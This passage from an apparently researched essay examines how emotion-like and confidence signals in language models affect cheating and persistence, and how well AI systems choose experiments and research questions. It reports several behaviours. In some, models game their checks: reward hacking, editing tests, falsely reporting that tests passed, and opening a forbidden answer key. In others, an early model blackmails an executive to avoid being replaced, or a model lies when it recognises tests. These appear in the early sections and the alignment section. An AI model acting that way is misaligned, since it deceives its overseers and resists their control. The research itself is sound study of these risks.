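Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a coding task with an impossible time limit. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and its first, correct solution was too slow. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then found a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work on other lists. AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The vector subsided after the model wrote the shortcut.

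Steering experiments showed that the desperation signal could cause cheating. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised the rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%, and that steering towards calm lowered it.

In another test, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%.

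The model's writing did not always reveal the signal. The model cheated as much when the team added desperation as when they subtracted calm. Subtracting calm led to outbursts in capital letters, but with added desperation the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A model's explanation of a choice can therefore leave out a signal that affected the choice, as a person's can.

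There is less evidence that the emotion vectors help. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust describes a coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active as the model used up its token budget, and the model then wrote that it needed to be efficient. She thinks the signal guided the model's behaviour adaptively. That may be right, but the example shows only that the vector's activity and the remark occurred together. The model could have written the same thing just from reading how much of its budget was left.

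The effects of steering also vary between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found measurable effects in all nine small models it tested. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B seven rejections in a row and then a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. But steering the model towards desperation did not reproduce the increase, perhaps because the researchers steered it only weakly.

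### Are these emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person with an emotion. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. They also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity. These representations track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. When the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

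The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional emotion" is too strong a term. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions about the threat and prepares the person to act, and these changes last for a while. They argue that Claude's vectors change the output without reorganising the processing in this way, and that the team has therefore found the model's concept of fear but nothing that works like fear. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

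Whether the vector is a concept or an emotion matters little for research judgement, as long as it marks options as good or bad and influences the choice. The absence of lasting changes would matter more, since a researcher's unease about a project has to last until she decides what to do about it. But Goldenberg and Gross go beyond the evidence in saying that no such changes occur, because the Anthropic experiments did not measure them. A language model also caches the results of its earlier processing and uses them later, so a signal could have delayed effects without staying active.

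In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the same text through the model again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant steering vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The more pleasant the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone, even though the text was the same every time. The effect was robust in five of the seven models.

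The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, so the models seem to have stored the pleasantness as a fact about the zone. The stored signal resembles a somatic marker in this respect. But neither zone was better, so the experiment supports only the causal reading. A signal that can make a model prefer Zone K7 for no reason could also make it prefer a research proposal for no reason.

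### A signal that the task is going badly

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that emotion-like states could help an agent decide when to persist, change its approach or give up. They draw on a theory that human feelings track how quickly we are approaching our goals. In this theory, frustration is a sign that an approach isn't working, and discouragement leads us to put less effort into goals we are unlikely to reach.

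*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a signal of this kind. The researchers had three models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, going well or badly, without using emotional words or stating how the task was going. They subtracted the average activations for stories where the task went well from those for stories where it went badly, and called the resulting vector "task badness". Its activation rose with the number of failed attempts in a message, and levelled off after about ten.

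They then gave the models coding problems with contradictory tests, which the models could not pass honestly. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated by editing the tests, then fell to about the level seen on solvable problems. However, 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no particular level led to cheating.

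On one problem the model cheated in 97% of runs. The table shows what happened when the team subtracted the vector, with the dose given as a fraction of the average length of the activations. The last column covers only the runs without cheating and shows how often the model's replies after a rejection pointed out the contradiction in the tests.

| Dose subtracted | Runs that cheated | Replies that noticed the contradiction |
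|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the lowest of these doses, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Subtracting desperation at the same dose reduced cheating only to 64%. At the highest dose, the model repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even just after receiving a message that they had failed. The signal therefore seems hard to separate from the model's ability to notice failure, and an agent without the signal might never abandon a bad project.

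Emotion seems to be an important part of this signal. When the team split task badness into a part that emotion vectors could account for and a remainder, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder reduced it only to 70%. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found a related overlap in models trained with rewards and punishments in an emotionally neutral maze. The vector for punished moves aligned with negative emotions and made words about failure and impossibility more likely.

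The experiments are better evidence that the signal affects persistence than that it improves persistence. The best response to an impossible problem is to stop and say so, but in the runs without cheating at the moderate dose, the model kept submitting fixes until it reached the limit. The doses were also about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise before a hack. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

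### Signals of confidence

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal closer to a value function. They created conversations in which a model had to rewrite a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and its only feedback was +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the model had worked out the rule, they compared its activations just before and just after it satisfied the rule in a new paragraph. The difference gave them a "value axis" for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

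The axis also worked on other tasks. On competition mathematics, its value was lower when the model described its answer as probably wrong, and dropped just before the model changed its approach. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict success and less likely to backtrack. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues connect this with a model's "taste", because a model working on a long task must repeatedly choose which direction to take.

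But the signal can respond to the wrong things. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When they told these copies to use the word when naming things in a program, the copies wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered towards high value. The "aha" from solving an anagram may mislead people in a similar way.

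Other researchers have tested whether a model's activations predict success before it writes anything. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that simple predictors scored above 0.7 for several models on mathematics and coding. When they let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer on mathematics, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the simple predictor's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible predictor still reached 0.76, so the information may still have been present but harder to extract. A research project involves far more reasoning than a mathematics problem, so a forecast made at the start may be even less reliable.

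Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that the stated confidence of every model they tested was too high, though most models predicted their own success better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, so the estimates were the main problem.

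Training can make a model's stated confidence a better predictor of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to match its stated confidence at each step to whether the whole attempt succeeded. The AUROC, which measures how well the confidence separates successes from failures, rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But the agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

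*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains how this can produce a high score. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task 100 times each, succeeding 90 times on the easy one and ten times on the hard one. A predictor that gives every easy attempt the same high number and every hard attempt the same low number has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish failing attempts from successful ones on the same task. Knowing which tasks are hard helps an agent choose what to attempt, but it needs information about the current attempt to decide when to abandon an approach.

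A model's uncertainty may become informative only late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three measures of uncertainty on questions that require long searches for information: the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of its words and the consistency of its answers. Early uncertainty did not predict failure, perhaps because agents in these searches often abandon one direction and try another.

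### Do agents act on what they represent?

An agent could also contain useful information and fail to use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on navigating a grid with hidden obstacles and shopping on a simulated website. They trained a simple predictor to identify the better action from the models' activations. In the grid, the predictor was right and the agent was wrong in 34–58% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In shopping, the predictor was right and the agent was wrong in 40–44% of cases.

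This resembles the patients with ventromedial damage who worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. The comparison is imperfect because Luo and colleagues trained their predictor on the right answers. The predictor may have combined facts about the map in a way that the model never does, in which case the model had the information needed for a judgement but hadn't made one.

Steering along the direction that the predictor used had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. Luo and colleagues did better with a method based on how the activations naturally change when one option becomes better than another. By using the predictor to decide when to steer, they raised the largest model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. Developers might therefore need to make a signal affect an agent's choices, as well as make it accurate.

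### Could these signals identify promising research?

The confidence signals estimate whether a model will achieve a goal someone has given it, but a researcher also has to judge whether the goal is worth achieving. An agent that always chose the experiment with the highest predicted chance of success would tend to avoid bold experiments like those in Kanke's study.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest a similar bias. They measured the value axis on 55,000 requests to chatbots and found the highest values on narrow tasks, such as extracting a figure from a document, and the lowest on open-ended or politically sensitive requests. Most research questions that are important are open-ended. Jiang and colleagues also found that raising the value of an option while the model read it did not make the model choose it more often. The axis may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to continue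 work than for choosing between proposals.

Emotion vectors affect which options a model chooses, so they are the better candidate for a signal that guides its choice of research. But none of these studies changed an emotion or confidence signal and then measured which research the model chose or how good that research was.

The preference experiment doesn't fill this gap. The 64 activities ranged from helping people to defrauding them, and a signal that separates these might not distinguish two sensible experiments in the same field. There was also no correct ranking of the activities to compare with the model's. "Blissful" steering raised an activity's score by 212 points without making the activity any better. A research agent steered the same way might just choose whichever proposal the experimenters had made more attractive.

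A direct test could use Kanke's design, which includes running every proposal. Researchers would record the emotion vectors and the value axis while the model read each proposal, then check whether these signals predicted the results better than the model's written assessment did. They would then weaken the signals and see whether the agent chose worse experiments. To test how well the agent chose a research direction, they would also need a way to judge how much each result mattered, because an agent could improve its success rate by choosing easier questions.

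## How well do AI systems choose research today?

The best AI systems now choose some kinds of experiment more efficiently than expert researchers, provided that someone else has set the problem and every result is scored. The evidence is weaker and less favourable when the systems also have to choose the question. The tests also use different standards for a good choice. Some measure whether an idea worked, while others measure only whether people liked it or had the same idea.

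### Choosing experiments

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn separate the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the results. The first model then designs its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or five days have passed. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts.

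The tasks are secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they did not use. The model has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well this small model predicts good text in each language. The pages include 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, but the two languages count equally. A sensible first experiment is to give every language the same share, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. After that, the model being tested must decide whether to filter out spam, change the shares or adjust the training settings, and it can't try everything.

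Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding model and budget, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that matches the expert's final score with half the computing has a "compute multiplier" of 2. If the model never reaches the expert's score, they check how soon the expert passed the model's score.

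Of the 20 models tested, the best, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because a model's results vary enormously from task to task. It is fairly clear that Opus 5.5 beat the experts on tasks like these, but not by how much. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The interval for another recent model, Fable 5.1, includes 1, so that model may have been no better than the experts.

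The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no similar acceleration. Recent progress has therefore been mostly in how quickly models reach a good result, and less in how good their final result is.

### Is this taste or optimisation?

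A model might do well on TasteVal just by knowing the standard methods and tuning them efficiently. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this objection to Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and accept much of it. They think progress on TasteVal, as on many other tests of AI research, has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", such as adjusting settings and adapting known techniques.

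Fable 5.0 searched the literature and classified 540 final submissions to assess how new the models' ideas were. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts introduced no new components either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. The lack of new components may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of GPU time more than a limit of the models.

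The models seem to depend on having a score to follow. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores for four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Opus 5.0 built its own tests instead, often from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden dataset, which is closer to what researchers do when nobody gives them a score.

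Jaffe and Sherburn also saw differences between human experts and Fable 5.1 in two other parts of research judgement: deciding which results to trust and deciding when to stop. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also put several training runs into each experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless there was a bug. These habits may do little harm when scores are reliable, as they are in TasteVal, but they could badly mislead a model in a field with noisy results.

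### Choosing among its own ideas

The agents in Kanke's study had more freedom. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments of their own. A review of the results by three AI auditors and a separate check for earlier work identified 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. The agents can clearly produce worthwhile experiments, but how well they can tell which of their own ideas are best is much less certain.

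The experiment an agent ranked first matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have. But Kanke could not show that it was any better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The ranking may have added nothing, or agents may tend to write down their best idea first, in which case they had made the judgement before anyone asked for a ranking.

The agents' forecasts of their results were better than a simple base rate, but not measurably better than forecasts from a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals. The agents had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, and a researcher would hope that this much extra preparation would improve their hunches.

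Most of the experiments were also cautious. About 66% built on the original paper, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. When Kanke asked the models to list obvious follow-ups to each paper, 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on the lists. For one paper, the four larger models each made one attempt alone and one as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment.

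### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic tested a smaller decision in more realistic conditions. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had led the session off course for a while. Various Claude models then read the session up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

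Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures do not mean that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher makes a good choice at 90 of 100 moments, a model makes a good choice at 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. At the ten moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will do better in about eight. Someone who looked only at those ten would conclude that the model beats the researcher 80% of the time. At the other 90, the model would do worse about 18 times, so the researcher chooses better overall.

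Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the researchers' choices only to compare models with each other. That comparison is fairer because the models all faced the same moments, and it suggests real improvement. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge also had information about what eventually worked, so it may have favoured suggestions that resembled the known solution over others that would also have worked.

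### Predicting which idea will work

If a researcher could tell in advance which of two ideas would work, she could skip many experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill using pairs of competing methods from published papers. For example, a pair might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and the right answer is the one that succeeded on more benchmarks.

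Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs of research ideas in their own areas of language processing, with five people judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 49%, which is no better than a coin toss. Using only the most accurate person on each topic raised the score to 27, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to identify those people. An AI system trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 right. With so few pairs, its lead over the best experts could easily be chance, though its lead over the majority vote is larger.

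Individual experts matched their group's majority vote 75% of the time. This is only a little more than chance, because five people guessing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards it. The experts were right no more often than chance.

The trained system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, compared with about 51% for the same model, GPT-4.1, without the training. Wen and colleagues trained it only to name the winner of each pair. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%, perhaps because the examples of reasoning came from the untrained model and were poor. The successful system's judgements resemble hunches, because they draw on many past outcomes and come without reasons.

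The system scored 64% on 35 unpublished ideas, which is probably closer to what a research group could expect on its own proposals. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since applied similar training to much smaller models. Special training may not be essential, because *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites studies in which language models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance.

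Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a harder version of the problem, asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. A simple forecast is that each experiment will score the same as the last one. Random variation in training limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models are about halfway between the accuracy of the simple forecast and that limit.

### Choosing questions

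Companies don't yet seem to trust AI systems with their research agendas. Kanke cites METR, which assessed agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set agendas or make budget decisions.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) tested how well AI models choose research questions in their field. They gave 19 models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former adviser. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of its own, with an important question about cause and effect and a way to answer it. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which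 study would teach us more if nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to suggest crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that had not. From January 2026, almost all leading models beat his designs more than half the time, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances separate cause from effect almost as well as a laboratory would. But the graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions.

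Both results should be treated with some caution. Snyder had to make his designs work with data that existed, while a model can propose a study that turns out to be impossible. Some of his papers are also decades old, and political scientists may expect more of a design now. The comparison favored Snyder in another way, because the models' questions were judged against the best-known work of his long career. The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better.

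In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how eight models choose where to take a project next. They gave the models the aims and results of 19 machine-learning papers. For each paper, the models chose between a next step that the paper recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. A choice counted only if the model made it with the options in both orders. The models chose the paper's recommendation in 45% to 67.5% of 80 comparisons, depending on the model. In a small pilot, ten people chose it 61% of the time, but the figures aren't comparable, because only the models had to give the same answer in both orders.

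Trehan and Chopra do not treat the recommended direction as the correct answer, and one of their checks supports that decision. A rule that always picked the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have scored 80%, higher than any of the models, so the score isn't a good measure of research taste. The TASTE benchmark from Baig and colleagues, on which the best model scored 60%, also measures agreement with researchers' preferences.

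### Is matching a community good judgement?

*IdeaTaste* compares AI agents' research proposals with the work of a whole field. The agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. Papers in a field don't match one another perfectly either, so the study used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. On average, the agents reached 18% of that level in matching the field's ideas and 26% in matching the papers the field cited.

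The agents used six models, none of them the strongest available and some of them small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the 18% is weak evidence of what the best models could do. A higher score also wouldn't necessarily mean better research. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, found something similar when they asked models to predict a field's later ideas. Models from the older Qwen2.5 family scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. The Qwen2.5 forecasts were also broader, though Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from this breadth. A forecast that researchers will "use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning" will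 match dozens of papers but won't help anyone decide what to work on.

IdeaTaste's strongest evidence that matching reflects a proposal's quality comes from a blind review. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored the AI proposals 20 points lower than the papers on expected success but only four points lower on presentation. Proposals that no paper had matched trailed the papers by 26 points on expected success, compared with 15 for matched proposals. The researchers concluded that the unmatched ideas were mostly weak, rather than simply overlooked by the community.

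That may be true on average, but the reviewers came from the same kind of community whose choices the benchmark uses as its standard. They also labelled the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, so the review wasn't very blind. And they rated expected success, which may differ from actual success. Kanke describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

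If a model's choices of research match a field's, it has learned what researchers in that field think is worth doing. Those researchers have a lot of experience, so their choices are a reasonable guide for a newcomer. But they can share a mistake, and a model that had learned to match biologists' choices in 1995 would not have chosen Karikó's work on messenger RNA.

A proposal that other people were about to carry out adds little, even when the field is right. An automated researcher would be most useful if it found good ideas that people were going to miss, but those ideas would get no credit under a matching score. The only way to tell them apart from ideas that people avoided for good reasons would be to carry them out.

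### Why do models choose experiments better than questions?

The simplest explanation is a lack of feedback. In TasteVal, a model usually gets a score within minutes of finishing an experiment, whereas the value of a question may take years to become clear. Two results fit this explanation. Wen and colleagues turned a model that was close to guessing into a fairly good forecaster by training it on 6,000 outcomes, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell when it could not see its scores. Better judgement in areas with good feedback may not carry over to areas without it. In an online discussion, a member of the TASTE team doubted that training on one kind of hard-to-verify research would transfer easily to others.

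Lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. Nobody scored the designs in Hall and Myers's test by running them, yet the 2026 models had become good at producing them. This may be because textbooks explain in detail what makes a design credible, so a model can learn the standard without seeing many outcomes. Textbooks say much less about what makes a question important.

Another explanation, suggested by Hall and Myers, is that people don't agree on what a good question is, so there is no standard for a model to meet. The low agreement among NIH reviewers about the significance of proposals fits this explanation. Hall and Myers also suggest that question quality may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a "relational good", something we value because a person made it.

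But graders with no shared standard would have preferred the models' questions about half the time. They mostly preferred Snyder's, so they must have had something in common, even if it was only a weak tendency or a standard that the AI graders applied more consistently than the human ones. The relational explanation has another problem, because the graders did not know who had written each proposal. They could have valued Snyder's questions for being human only if they had guessed which ones were his.

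A third possibility is that models lack a signal for importance that works like a researcher's excitement about one problem and boredom with another. This would fit Kanke's study, in which agents produced many good experiments but showed little skill in ranking them. It would also fit Polanyi's view that scientists use their passions to judge what is worth knowing. The value axis that Jiang and colleagues found could not serve as this signal, because it tracks progress rather than importance.

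The evidence for this explanation is only indirect, however, and if models lacked affect-like signals in general, it would be hard to explain why the same kinds of model choose experiments so well. If a signal is missing, it is probably a specific one, most likely because nothing in training rewarded the model for recognising important questions. Wen and colleagues' system shows that a model can be trained to judge promise quickly when there are enough outcomes to learn from.

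Explicit reasoning can also supply some of the judgement that research needs. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 with different amounts of thinking and found that its multiplier rose with the number of tokens it used. The most extreme version had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict its results in numbers and to list in advance the conditions for stopping an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the normal one, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking it was forced to do may have added nothing. If the benefit is real, a written rule can partly replace a model's instinct for when to stop.

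The feedback explanation has the best support, and disagreement among judges makes the problem worse because a model trained on their opinions gets contradictory feedback. But the split between experiments and questions can be overstated. IdeaTaste appears to show the opposite pattern, with agents coming up with a field's problems more easily than its approaches. This is partly because approaches are more specific, and human papers seldom match one another on them either. Relative to the human level, Llama 4 Scout was about equally weak on problems, motivations, approaches and plans.

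### What do high scores imply about emotion?

Opus 5.5 has no body, yet it chose experiments more efficiently than the best of the human experts. This is strong evidence against the claim that good research decisions require signals from a body, though it refutes the claim only for decisions like those in TasteVal, where the problem is fixed and the score is reliable. A defender of the claim could still argue that bodily emotion is necessary for choosing research questions, where no machine has yet shown such a clear advantage.

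A defender could also say that the models' judgement came indirectly from human feelings. The models learned from papers by researchers who got excited, bored and worried, and nearly everything the models did in TasteVal adapted methods that those researchers had invented. That may be true, but it only explains where the judgement came from. A system that can use that judgement without having the feelings doesn't need them when it chooses.

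The scores are much weaker evidence on whether good research judgement requires feelings, because there is no accepted test for whether Opus 5.5 feels anything. They also don't show how people choose research. A machine could choose well without emotion even if Damasio were right that people can't.

The models' weakness at choosing questions also doesn't support the claim that good research judgement requires feelings. The doctoral students who compared questions for Hall and Myers presumably had normal emotions, but they disagreed about which questions were better. The 25 researchers in Wen and colleagues' study had feelings and experience, and as a group they picked the better idea 49% of the time.

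## What does this imply for training AI to do alignment research?

AI companies hope to eventually automate much of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. So far, models have shown good research judgement mainly when someone else sets the problem and results come back quickly. Alignment researchers often have to choose their own problems and wait longer for results. So an agent could learn to judge ordinary machine-learning experiments very well and still have poor hunches about which safety work matters.

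### Why is feedback scarce?

Suppose a researcher invents a training method to make models honest, and the trained model passes every honesty test she has. The method may have worked, or the model may have learned to recognise tests and will lie when it has something to gain. Her test scores would be the same either way, and she can't safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm. She may have to wait years to learn whether the method works on a far more capable model that nobody has built yet, and other people may build on her conclusion in the meantime.

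*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about. Other sciences face similar problems but usually get to correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. A company that wrongly concludes a powerful AI system is safe might discover its mistake only after deploying the system.

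Some kinds of alignment research give much better feedback than others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) divides research into three types by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improves. In "normal science", experts argue about what a result means but can usually make progress with more data. In conceptual research, such as predicting the motives of a superintelligent system, people have to rely almost entirely on thinking about the question. Carlsmith regards a lot of alignment research as normal science. An agent could learn useful hunches about that kind of work from experience, but in conceptual research it might learn only which arguments people find convincing.

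### What could train an agent's judgement?

Experts' opinions are the easiest signal to collect. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* describes a project in which Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn asked 110 research group leaders to rate how interesting they found 4,400 AI-generated ideas. The leaders gave nearly a quarter of the ideas a 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained two systems to predict the ratings, so that they could estimate how interesting new ideas were without asking anyone.

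A system trained this way learns what interests senior scientists, along with their fashions and blind spots. In alignment research, its training data would also be contradictory, given how little the safety researchers in TASTE agreed with each other.

Journals offer a much larger record of judgements. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced published articles to their research questions and theoretical framing, then trained language models to predict which of four journal tiers each article came from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across eight fields, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

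In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%, while eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. A majority vote among journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% on the articles where the vote wasn't tied. Part of the trained model's advantage comes from learning where to draw the lines between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put 87% of the articles in the same tier. Without the training, GPT-4.1 could already rank ideas fairly well. When Gong and colleagues showed models two ideas at a time, it ordered them correctly in 76% of cases, compared with 84% for a trained version.

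The trained models' confidence also tracked their accuracy, unlike the management experts'. Across the eight fields, the models' most confident tenth of predictions was right about 95% of the time on average. An automated researcher would benefit from hunches like that. But these hunches are about where an article will appear, and Gong and colleagues warn that the models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms. Standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. Alignment is a young field that publishes much of its work on blogs and forums, so it has no comparable publication record to train models on.

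A model can be trained on benchmark results to predict which ideas will work, whether or not anyone likes them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* used 11,488 pairs of ideas, with both ideas in a pair tested on the same benchmark. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Most of the training pairs came from language processing. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 46.0%.

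This signal has a more serious weakness in alignment research. An agent trained on the results of honesty tests would learn which methods help models pass those tests. If a model that is honest only when it recognises a test scores as well as one that is always honest, the agent's hunches won't help it tell the two apart, however accurately it predicts the scores.

Both projects also tried training models to reason in words before they answered. In management, reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached only 40.3%, well below direct training on the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model also did better without reasoning on pairs like those it had trained on, but the best reasoning version scored about three points higher on pairs from other areas. Quick judgements may therefore work best in familiar areas, while explicit reasoning transfers slightly better to new ones. The written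 reasons were not always sound. One version learned to say that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

The most direct training signal would be the outcome of a whole project. Carlsmith notes that such outcomes are few and arrive slowly. Wen and colleagues needed 6,000 outcomes to train their forecaster. A company running 100 six-month projects at a time would need 30 years to collect that many. Running 1,000 at a time would take three years, but by then the models and methods would have changed. The agent would also have to learn about hundreds of decisions from each outcome. Finally, somebody would have to judge whether each alignment project had succeeded, and waiting until the end to give the reward doesn't help if the judges still can't tell whether a safety method works.

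### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

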